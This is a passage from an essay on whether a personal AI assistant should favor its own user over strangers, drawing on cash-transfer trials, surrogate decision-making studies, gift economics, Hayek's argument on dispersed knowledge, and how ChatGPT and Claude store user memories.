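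They conclude that cash is best for improving people's overall welfare and vouchers are best for improving their diets. So whether choosing for someone is better than letting her choose depends partly on whose idea of a benefit is used. The same question arises over how to spend the nurse's hour. The woman may want help with her insurance form, while a doctor would rather the nurse looked at her medicines.

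In Rwanda the households' own choices look better informed than the program's. Gikuriro ran savings groups, and its participants did save more. Households that received cash of equal cost instead paid off debts, bought more assets and consumed more; consumption was about 19 percent lower under the program. The savings groups typically paid about 5 percent interest a year, while loans cost an average of 22 percent from microfinance lenders and as much as 60 percent or more informally. For a family with debts, paying them off was probably the better use of money, and the family knew about its debts. However, neither form of help improved children's growth or reduced anemia within the 13 months of the study, although these were the main aims. (A cash transfer of more than $500 did produce modest gains in growth.)

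The evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that people should choose for themselves comes from Kenya. Shapiro (2017), in *Evaluating the impact of recipient choice in aid provision*, registered a trial with 3,000 people and three programs: farm training, costing $15 a person; seeds and fertilizer, costing $35 or $75 depending on the area; and 25 vaccinated chicks with some feed, costing $120. Before anyone received anything, the researchers found out how much cash each person would value as much as the program they were offered. They then randomly assigned each person to the program or to cash equal to its cost, so some people got the option they valued more and others didn't.

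*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019) reports that six months later, getting the preferred option had made no difference to people's consumption, food security, assets, psychological well-being or feelings of autonomy, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect of any meaningful size. In the terms of the model, *r* × *s* was close to zero. The trial can't show whether people predicted badly which option would do them more good or the options were about equally good for each person. People who received cash felt more autonomy and respect than those who received a program, whichever they had preferred.

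The result weakens the argument that letting people choose their help improves outcomes, but it doesn't restore the argument for having a well-informed giver choose for them. If people's preferences poorly predict which help will work, an assistant whose records mainly cover its user's preferences is unlikely to choose better.

A smaller test in Rwanda supports the same conclusion. Researchers let some households that received cash choose between a lump sum and twelve monthly payments, and assigned the rest to one or the other. Many wanted the monthly payments, but their choices didn't seem to reflect which form would benefit them more. The form made little difference, so choosing well would have brought little gain.

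*Cash, Food, and Vouchers* (Leight and Gentilini, 2025) reviews head-to-head trials in about ten countries. It finds few meaningful differences between cash and food in their effects on consumption, food security or assets, and finds that cash is generally cheaper to deliver. But it also reports that most households surveyed in an Indian study preferred food, and many worried that they would not use cash well. Most recipients in Ethiopia's national program wanted at least part of their payment in food, especially when prices were high, while households closer to markets or with more secure food supplies tended to prefer cash. Money lets people use what they know about their own needs only if there are several things to spend it on, and in a famine or war there may be no food in the market to buy.

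Donors can nonetheless do a lot of good without knowing the recipients. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combines 115 studies of 72 cash programs in poorer countries and finds positive average effects on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, school enrollment and children's height. Donors who send cash can let the recipients decide what they need, rather than relying on aid workers to judge, as Singer's donors to refugees did.

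The clinic can't divide an early appointment as it could money, but the receptionist could ask both patients which times they can manage. That would achieve most of what cash achieves in the trials.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the assistant knows both means and how good its own estimates are. An overconfident assistant would overestimate its *r* for its user and favor her too often. The assistant also can't ask questions before it chooses, although one easy phone call might raise its *r* for the man. The model also puts all benefits on a single scale, as though an hour of a nurse's time could be worth 26.98 to one person and 24.33 to another. Doctors make comparisons of this kind when they decide whom to see first, but only roughly.

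The model also leaves out who is entitled to what, which is a more serious omission. If the man had confirmed the Thursday slot but the woman could expect one unit more from it, the formula would give her the slot. Most people would say that the slot is his and that the assistant may not take it from him, however well it knows her needs. Someone who accepts the model can respect such rights by first ruling out any option that would violate them and then choosing the best of what remains.

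Fairness is harder to add as a limit. If the patients have equal claims, it might be fair to go by who asked first or toss a coin, even if one would gain slightly more. The man could also complain, like the teacher's neglected pupils, that he lost only because nobody had kept notes on him.

Promises usually count in favor of the principal. If the assistant owes the woman something because it agreed to act for her, one could add a fixed amount, say 5 units, to her side of the comparison. With *s* at 1, she would then come out ahead of the slightly sicker man, 25.70 to 22.23. But knowledge would contribute only 0.47 of her 5.47-unit head start. The other 5 would apply even if she had installed the assistant that morning.

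## How well people know those close to them

In the model of the nurse's hour, the assistant's assumed *r* was 0.6 for its user and 0.2 for the stranger. Researchers have measured something close to *r* in people by asking relatives, couples or friends to predict what someone close to them would choose, then comparing the prediction with that person's own answer. To support the argument from knowledge, these predictions must be more accurate than those of an outsider who knows only what people in general want.

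### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient can't speak for herself and hasn't named anyone to decide for her, most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a spouse or an adult child. The surrogate has to make the decision the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006), a systematic review, collected the evidence on how well surrogates do this. An unconscious patient can't confirm that the surrogate got it right, so the studies used imaginary cases. One asked patients to suppose that a stroke had left them in a coma, breathing by machine, with recovery unlikely after several months, and to say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Each surrogate separately guessed the patient's answer.

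The review covered 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates correctly predicted patients' wishes about 68 percent of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the usual remedies didn't help. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the relatives whom state law would have appointed, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Several studies found that physicians did worse than surrogates, so relatives do know something that doctors don't. In *Physicians’ Predictions of Elderly Outpatients’ Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Druley, Ditto and colleagues, 1993), 17 physicians predicted the wishes of 57 elderly patients, and those who had known a patient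 longer were no more accurate.

The strongest evidence that discussion doesn't improve surrogates' predictions comes from a randomized trial. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a surrogate the patient had chosen, usually a spouse or child. In the control group, surrogates predicted the patient's treatment wishes without any preparation. In the other four groups, they first read a document in which the patient described either her wishes in particular scenarios or her general values, and in two of those groups they also discussed it with her. Neither the documents nor the discussions significantly improved the surrogates' accuracy for any scenario or treatment. But when the patient had never written such a document before, the pairs who talked believed afterwards that the surrogate understood her better.

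Longer and more structured conversations have done somewhat better since. In *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 426 patient-surrogate pairs at dialysis clinics, where trained staff led some of the pairs through a session that typically took an hour. Two weeks later, 61.0 percent of the pairs who had the session agreed about the goals of care in both of two scenarios, up from 42.4 percent before the trial. Among pairs who received the usual care, agreement rose from 39.0 to 50.3 percent, which suggests that just answering the questions got some families talking. In a Swiss trial with 115 severely ill patients, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, the surrogate or the doctor knew the patient's wishes in 62 percent of cases after a consultation with a trained facilitator,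 and in 30 percent without one.

These trials show that relatives can learn a patient's wishes if someone takes them through the right questions. They also show how much relatives hadn't learned from years of living with the patient. After an hour on that one subject, almost four in ten of the dialysis pairs still didn't match.

### What an outsider would have guessed

Even 68 percent overstates how well relatives know patients' wishes, because many patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compared the answers of 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient could have tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about them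 and always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Surrogates predicted only one of the five refusals. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from slightly below zero to 0.18.

Couples in Switzerland show the same pattern. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, used a survey of 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same questions. Asked whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought recovery of their faculties unlikely, 81.3 percent answered correctly. Yet 94.6 percent of the sample wanted to forgo it, so a stranger with that one figure would have done better. (About a tenth of the respondents said that they had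 no idea.)

Shalowitz and colleagues used surveys of the American public to turn this observation into a rule, the "population-based treatment indicator." It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It uses only the patient's medical outlook. In the scenarios from the earlier studies that described the treatment and the outlook clearly enough to apply the rule, it was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time. Both figures are higher than surrogates' 68 percent accuracy across the earlier studies, probably because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios.

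Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, had already found that a model of this sort predicted patients' choices more accurately than surrogates did. They asked healthy people over 65, and their surrogates, about four treatments in nine illnesses, three times over two years. The model predicted whatever most patients had chosen, and adding facts such as age and gender didn't change its lead.

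This counts against the premise that we know the needs of people close to us better than those of strangers, at least for decisions about life support. A doctor treating a stranger can use the survey as easily as a patient's daughter can. In the model, *s* is low here once we account for what most people want, so knowing the patient personally adds little.

The rule is, however, wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive in a coma. A daughter may know that her father is one of them, and then only she can correct the rule's prediction. To support the argument from knowledge, we need evidence of how often relatives recognize that a patient's wishes are unusual, which overall accuracy doesn't provide. The tPA scenario is discouraging on this point, but five refusals are too few to settle it.

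### Predictors that know the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues hoped for a better rule that would use more facts about the patient. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use large surveys to link people's treatment choices to factors such as age, religion, education, attitudes and past experiences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces this history. Critics objected that a decision about a patient should rest on her own values, not on what people of her age and religion tend to want.

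Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, answered with a language model further trained on the individual's own data, such as her social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects this version too. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* replies to the published criticisms, granting that some have weight but denying that they are reasons not to develop the predictor, which is still a proposal.

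It would also be much like the woman's assistant, since both would work from an individual's records. Early tests of the idea are modest. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, three experts rated a model's treatment advice for simulated patients 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, measured predictions directly, using GPT-4, a model from 2023. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 percent accuracy. When the researchers varied the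 number of answers it saw, five gave 53 percent, barely better than tossing a coin, and ten gave 64 percent, after which accuracy levelled off. Cheng and colleagues call this comparable to human surrogates, but the questions were different, and choices between two reasonable treatments are less lopsided than the question of life support in a coma. The result does support a small version of the premise, because records of what one person has chosen helped to predict what that person would choose next. (Language models can also make predictions about people of whom they have no record, and the stranger at the clinic would benefit from that.)

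### Confidence and familiarity

An agent that favors the people it knows has to judge how well it knows them, and people judge this badly. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied dating couples once and college roommates over time. People in longer and more involved relationships tended to be more confident in their impressions of the other person, but they were not consistently more accurate, on matters ranging from a partner's sexual history to favorite activities. Couples were somewhat better than roommates at predicting which activities the other would like, such as going to a bar or playing board games. Their predictions correlated with the true answers at 0.57, compared with 0.44 for roommates.

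Swiss respondents who were more confident that they knew their partner's wishes tended to know them somewhat better. More than 80 percent thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well. Respondents got an average of 5.1 out of 11 answers exactly right, and those who said "very well" about the end of life in general got 0.66 more right than those who said "not very well" or "not at all". On three questions about medical treatment, the gap was 0.52. But 42 percent of the people who claimed to know their partner's wishes were wrong about how much the choice of where to die mattered to him or her.

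Knowing someone well can even make it harder to learn about them. In *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, Lerouge and Warlop (2006) asked people to predict someone else's attitudes to products and gave them feedback on the person's actual attitudes. With this feedback, people could do worse for someone they knew well than for a stranger. Lerouge and Warlop's explanation is that people tend to rely on what they already remember about someone they know well, whereas with a stranger they have little to go on except the feedback. Our own tastes also mislead us. *Can't find the perfect gift?* (2007) describes research by Andrew Gershoff, a marketing professor, who says that the more we like a possible gift ourselves, the worse we are at estimating whether others will like it.

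Consumer research offers figures that can replace the invented ones in the model. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict attitudes, interests and purchases. The correlation between prediction and truth was 0.51 for their own spouse and 0.08 for the average American consumer. If the assistant's *r* were 0.51 for the woman and 0.08 for the man, her head start with *s* at 10 would be 5.0 units, a little more than the 4.65 of the original example. But for entirely new products, an earlier study by Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale found a correlation of only 0.27 between spouses, which would cut the head start to 2.2. These figures are rough, because guessing the average consumer's answers isn't the same as guessing a particular stranger's. Still, they suggest that the premise holds much better for everyday tastes than for life support.

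### Presents

Gifts test how well people know each other's tastes with more at stake than a questionnaire, because givers spend their own money on their guesses. Joel Waldfogel's *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993) reports a survey of Yale undergraduates, who estimated what their presents had cost and what they were worth to them in cash, leaving sentimental value aside. Waldfogel concluded that holiday giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of the gifts. Presents from friends and partners kept most of their value, while those from the extended family lost the most, about a third. Grandparents, whose presents did badly, were also especially likely to give money, which suggests that some of them realized they didn't know what their grandchildren wanted.

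Economists have disputed the loss. Solnick and Hemenway (1996) surveyed a different group and found that on average people valued their presents above cost. List and Shogren (1998) held an auction in which students could sell presents for real money, and found that the students' total valuations, sentiment included, exceeded the price. Some of the disagreement is about what to count as a present's value. Someone may refuse to sell a scarf for twice its price because her sister gave it to her, but her refusal doesn't show whether her sister knew her taste. People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it.

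The difference between friends and grandparents matters more for the argument from knowledge than the size of the average loss, and it is the best evidence in the gift studies that closeness helps. But friends are also the same age as the recipient and shop in the same places, so their advantage may come largely from being students, which a stranger at the same university would share. In *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?* (2005), Waldfogel compared presents with people's own purchases and estimated that people got 10 to 18 percent more value per dollar from what they bought themselves. Even givers who know someone well usually choose worse for her than she does.

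### Choices and needs

All these studies compare relatives' and friends' answers with what the person says she wants, but people change their minds. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) put the same questions to 85 older people in Granada 18 months apart, and 86 percent kept the same preferences. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people worked through five scenarios to train a prototype AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine revised at least one preference in the process. One said that the scenarios brought out "minute nuances" that a multiple-choice form would have missed. A husband who remembers his wife's answer may therefore still be wrong about what she wants, and some of the error in the surrogate studies comes from the questions asked.

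The questions about treatment preferences are also far removed from daily life, where we use most of what we know about each other. Gill and Swann (2004), in *On What It Means to Know Someone*, argue that people are accurate about what they need to know to get on with each other. In one of their studies, members of a group agreed more about how one of them behaved in settings they shared than about how that person behaved elsewhere. A husband may be unable to say whether his wife would want a ventilator but know that she skips her tablets when she is away from home. The father who talks about football at the dentist has knowledge of this kind, which no survey of treatment preferences would measure. An assistant might similarly know a good deal about its user's appointments and travel and much less about whatever she has never asked it to handle.

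What someone chooses can also differ from what she needs. In the Kenyan aid trial, for instance, getting what they preferred did not leave people measurably better off. A surrogate who departs from the patient's wishes may also have understood them correctly. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not put their own completely aside, and that some apparent errors may come from a different attitude to risk. Comparing questionnaires can't show whether such a surrogate serves her partner's needs better or worse.

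Patients may also care who decides, apart from whether the decision is the one they would have made. Shalowitz and colleagues say that the current reliance on families seems to fit what patients want, and they ask whether people care more about the decision or about who makes it. If a woman is told that a statistical rule would predict her wishes as well as her daughter could, and she still wants her daughter to decide, her reason can't be that her daughter knows her wishes best.

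## Hayek's dispersed knowledge and personal AI agents

A daughter may predict her father's wishes no better than a survey does and still know things that no survey covers, such as which neighbor has his spare key. Hayek argued that a society makes better use of such facts if it leaves decisions to the people who know them. His argument seems to apply to personal AI agents, since each one has the facts about a single user.

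### Hayek's argument

The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), during a long dispute over whether a central board could run an economy. Ludwig von Mises had argued that it couldn't, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no real market prices for them, and the board could not compare one use with another. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a well-informed board could set the prices itself. In Lange's version, it would raise a price when goods ran short and lower it when they piled up.

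Hayek argues that the facts needed to make the best use of a society's resources exist only as incomplete and often contradictory fragments held by separate people. If one mind had them all, finding that best use would be a matter of logic. A panel of experts might have the scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, but it would lack what he calls "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers has this kind of knowledge, as does an estate agent who knows which opportunities are currently open.

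A central office can't simply collect such knowledge. Circumstances change daily, so a report may be out of date when it arrives. Statisticians also have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concludes that the decision should be made by the "man on the spot" or with his active cooperation.

The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, however, and Hayek's answer is prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know about the mine, only how scarce tin has become relative to the other things they use.

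Some knowledge is even harder to pass on because, as the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out, people know more than they can say. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The shipper could read a list of half-empty ships over the telephone if someone at the planning office had time to listen, but a baker who judges dough by its feel couldn't put that knowledge into a list.

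### Assistants as people on the spot

An impartial planner assigning all the medical appointments in a city would need to know each patient's shifts, child care and bus times, which change every week. If every patient had an assistant, each assistant could act on its own user's circumstances as soon as they changed. Together the assistants would use far more knowledge than the planner could collect, though each looked after only one person. Hayek credits Lerner with stressing that prices lead people who pursue their own interests to serve the general interest. An assistant that pursues its user's interests may also serve the general interest.

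Several writers on AI agents make similar arguments. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), a paper from the company Fewsats, predicts that agents will make markets much more efficient. But it lists among agents' advantages that they can share their knowledge perfectly. This fits poorly with the analogy between personal agents and Hayek's individuals, because Hayek wanted to decentralize decisions precisely because knowledge is hard to share.

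Some experimental evidence suggests that markets of AI agents can work. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a simulated market that paid small agents with access to different data to do parts of a research task. The market achieved 82 percent of the accuracy gain that a stronger model showed over a single small one, at about a tenth of the stronger model's cost. However, these agents were all contributing to the same answer, so the result supports dividing work among agents but isn't evidence about agents whose users compete for the same thing.

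Such markets also require agents that can assess their own position. According to *MarketBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as market participants, older schemes in which programs bid for work succeed when the agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately. The woman's assistant would similarly have to estimate how much an early appointment is worth to her, and her request for one isn't enough to determine that.

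### Deciding for another person

Unlike Hayek's shipper, who acts on his own knowledge and loses money if he is wrong, an AI assistant acts on a partial record of what its user knows and wants, and the user bears the consequences of its mistakes. Hayek's principle that decisions should be left to the person on the spot therefore implies that many decisions should go back to the user. But he also allows for decisions made with that person's active cooperation, which leaves room for an assistant that checks with the user first.

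Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries that assistants could centralize decisions while appearing to decentralize them. If a few companies design the systems that frame everyone's choices, people may end up following priorities that did not come from them. He prefers assistants that ask good questions and leave the judgment to the user. This takes longer, though, and a person may want an assistant because she has too many decisions to make.

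*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews early economic models of AI agents acting for consumers. Agents that search and compare prices tirelessly should bring real markets closer to the ideal markets of economic theory. But people can't specify all their preferences in advance, so an agent will sometimes buy something that doesn't suit its user. If enough agents make such mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

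Prices stay accurate if each consumer has little effect on them and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Assistants that run on the same model may not meet that condition. If a popular model overrates one brand of shoes, demand for those shoes will rise although people don't like them any better than before. (Mistakes can also help consumers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices push prices down by enough to leave consumers better off overall.)

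In Annie Liang's model, "AI clones" search for a partner on a person's behalf. A clone can consider an unlimited number of other clones with almost no effort, but it represents its person slightly inaccurately. When a good match depends on enough different qualities, even small errors make the clone's search worse than meeting just two people in person. An agent's wide search is therefore most useful when few qualities matter. Choosing a clinic appointment depends mostly on time, place and urgency, so an assistant is much better suited to that than to choosing a partner.

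Bargaining raises a different problem, because a person often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than she is. It should be much easier to give this attitude to an AI agent than to a human one. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone uses such agents, a race to the bottom could destroy the gains from agreement. For example, two assistants might hold out for Thursday morning when their users would have quickly agreed on a swap if they had talked to each other.

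### When one company holds the files

If both patients at the clinic used the same company's assistant, the company might hold both their records, and their circumstances would then no longer be dispersed in Hayek's sense. The company might still stop each assistant from reading the other user's file, and privacy would be a good reason to do so. But each assistant would then lack knowledge of the other patient because of a rule, not because that knowledge is hard to move.

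Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in general. AI can turn local knowledge, including some that people couldn't put into words, into data that a central office can copy. It also lets the office process far more data. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so whoever owns the ovens has more bargaining power and more reason to put effort into the business.

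If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, they should own the ovens. Headquarters can't use an oven well without knowing the neighborhood's tastes, and a manager who owns hers has more reason to learn them. Once AI can record what she knows, headquarters can acquire the oven and the knowledge together. Central ownership is then certain to produce more value if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Here *λ* is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together, and *α* is the share of that effort's value without coordination that she could achieve on her own. If she could achieve a fifth of that value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. It may also be better below that, depending on how much headquarters' own effort is worth.

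The model also covers a headquarters that can attend to only *K* of its *N* cafés. If the cafés are alike, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *α* still at one fifth, *λ* must exceed about 2.49 for central control to be justified if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises *K*, so it makes central control easier to justify even if it learns nothing new about any café.

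Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell its stores when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that information technology can move decisions to the center, but they predate today's AI, and cookie sales are fairly regular. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local judgment to keep an advantage in rare situations and where people's preferences are unusual, but think this advantage will shrink.

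In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge could also move the other way, from the center to local decision-makers. A franchise's headquarters knows a great deal about marketing and supply chains that is hard to put into words, while many local decisions just follow the manual. AI might give a restaurant owner the forecasting skills of a large chain and let her run the restaurant without joining one. He also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. It is hard to tell which effect will be larger, but in both, AI makes it easier to move knowledge to whoever makes the decision.

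This applies especially to assistants, because their records are so easy to copy. But what the woman knows and can't say is missing from those records. Polanyi's point is therefore a reason to leave decisions to her, but it gives her assistant no advantage over a planner with the same file.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a program that runs a central planner and two kinds of market in the same simulated economies, each with 150 industries and 140 firms. The program scores them by a "loss" that combines eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality and corruption, so lower is better. Over ten economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with extra protection against shocks. The planner also won in a hundred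 further economies.

He doesn't regard this as evidence that planning is better. The program assigns firms to industries at random and doesn't let them move, so in a typical economy about 40 percent of industries have no firm. It also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights. The planner receives a slightly noisy version of the local information that Hayek said no planner could gather. The simulation may show how well a planner can do once it has that knowledge, which Hayek never disputed.

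In a simulated fuel shortage, the planner left about 8 percent of the demand for essential goods unmet, against 78 percent in the ordinary market. Fernández Salguero attributes the difference to a rule that puts essential goods first, which only the planner had. A city full of personal assistants could have such a rule too. For example, clinics could keep some early appointments for the sickest patients and let assistants compete for the rest.

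### Appointments without prices

Hayek's argument also depends on institutions. Gogoll's reconstruction of it in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) includes competition and property rights among its conditions. A manufacturer who wants more tin has to buy it from someone who owns it, at a price that reflects what other people would pay. He can ignore other people's needs because the price already makes him give something up for the tin.

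The woman's assistant takes the Thursday slot at no extra cost, and nothing in the transaction shows how much the other patient needs it or whether his inquiry gave him any claim to it. The same problem arises when an assistant writes to strangers on its user's behalf. If it emails fifty landlords to find one apartment, the landlords spend time on messages that took the sender almost no effort. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such congestion could cancel out the gains from easier searching.

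The clinic could auction its appointments, but the highest bid might come from the richest patient rather than the sickest. We also can't assume that AI agents would make prices informative. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues to a yes-or-no question and let them trade a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. The clues together settled the answer, so perfect traders would have moved the price to the correct value. In the two easiest versions, the price in the median market implied a probability of almost 1 for the right answer. This fell to 0.73 in a harder version and to 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest, where traders had to work out what the others had inferred from one another. More capable models tested in April 2026 did better on the three easier versions but not on the hardest. People also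 tend to manage only about two steps of such reasoning.

Gogoll argues that organizations have nothing like prices to bring together ethically relevant knowledge. In one of his examples, a software developer knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after deletion but sees this as a technical detail, not a question of users' privacy. At the clinic, the assistant knows the woman's shifts and the receptionist may know the man's complaint, but no price will combine those facts, so someone has to ask.

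Economists have designed ways to allocate things without prices, such as matching systems that assign places according to people's rankings. In a *strategy-proof* system, nobody can do better by misreporting her preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that these systems worked better with AI agents than with people, who often misunderstand the rules. A clinic could have both patients' assistants rank the available times and use its own judgment of urgency to settle conflicts. Each assistant could then report only its user's preferences without harming anyone. But the system would have to include patients without assistants, and it would need honest information about how ill everyone was.

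### Who decides and who comes first

Hayek argues that each decision should go to whoever best knows the relevant facts and can act on them in time. The woman's assistant is better placed than a city planner to decide which times to request, but it is badly placed to decide whether her need is greater than the other patient's. The person on the spot for that decision is the receptionist, or a nurse who can speak to both patients. Gogoll cites the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling for the general rule that authority should go to whoever has the knowledge that is hard to transfer, although this makes it harder to control how they use that authority.

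Hayek's examples don't support the further step of favoring whichever person the decision-maker knows better. The shipper's knowledge of half-empty steamers is a good reason to let him decide what goes on board, but not a reason for him to carry an old acquaintance's goods when a stranger offers more.

Hayek's argument could still support some partiality indirectly. If each assistant reports on its own user and the clinic decides, the clinic can use knowledge that no single assistant has. In that system, the woman's assistant may reasonably argue only for her. How well this works will depend on whether anyone reports on the man. If no one does, the receptionist may hear about her shifts but not his.

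## What an assistant records about its user

If each assistant reports on its own user and the clinic decides, the quality of the reports limits the quality of the decision. An assistant's report depends on what it has on file, and even after a year of use, the file may lack the fact that matters on a particular day.

Suppose that in March the woman asked her assistant to polish an email to her manager, which mentioned in passing that her new tablets left her too drowsy to drive before ten in the morning. In June the receptionist offers her an appointment on Thursday at eight in the morning. To use the March remark, the software must have selected and saved it at the time. It must now retrieve the note and add it to the model's *context*, the text the model receives before it composes a reply. The model must then infer that the drowsiness is a problem for an eight o'clock appointment. Any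 of these steps can lose the fact or change it.

### What ChatGPT and Claude keep

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines past chats into a current picture of the user. A stronger version of that process became the basis of the whole memory system in June 2026.

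According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, by late 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, though not every plan or country had all of these. If the woman had connected her mail, the assistant might find the remark about the tablets in the email she sent, even if it had noted nothing in March. But ChatGPT looks for personal details only when they are likely to improve the answer, so her request for an appointment would have to trigger a search that included her mail.

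Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete entries, switch memory off, or use a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. But OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. If the woman tells ChatGPT not to mention her tablets again, it should bring them up less, but the original chat is still saved. If she deletes that chat, ChatGPT may still keep a separate note about the tablets.

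Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps short notes sorted by topic. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude adds to these notes during a chat without being asked, and that users can open, edit or delete each one. On paid plans, Claude can also search a user's old chats. The notes may cover people in the user's life, such as a manager or sister, but only as the user has described them. Chats kept in a project, which is a separate workspace, have their own memory.

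By default, Claude doesn't store notes on sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. Unless the woman had changed that setting before March, Claude would have no note about her tablets, and changing it in June would not add her earlier remark. On a paid plan, Claude could still find the remark by searching the old chat. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude could consider when planning meals once the user turns the setting on. Claude doesn't save some information, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks. Many people will be glad of these limits, but with the default setting, Claude's notes are likely to cover a person's work and habits much better than her health, which is what a clinic needs to know about.

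Anthropic is also testing a way to export Claude's memory and to import memories from other companies' assistants, so a user can give a second assistant nearly everything the first has recorded about her.

### From a remark to a note

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits ChatGPT's older saved notes, using the conversation histories of 80 regular users. Most lived in the United States and Europe, and all had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it to research. The histories contained 2,050 notes, from 65 of the users. In conversations that produced at least one note, ChatGPT saved something after about one message in eleven.

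Only 84 of the notes (4 percent) followed a message explicitly asking for one. Dash and colleagues found these requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT logs, searches for such requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and includes near matches. But even if the true share were several times higher, the software would still have chosen most of what went into the files.

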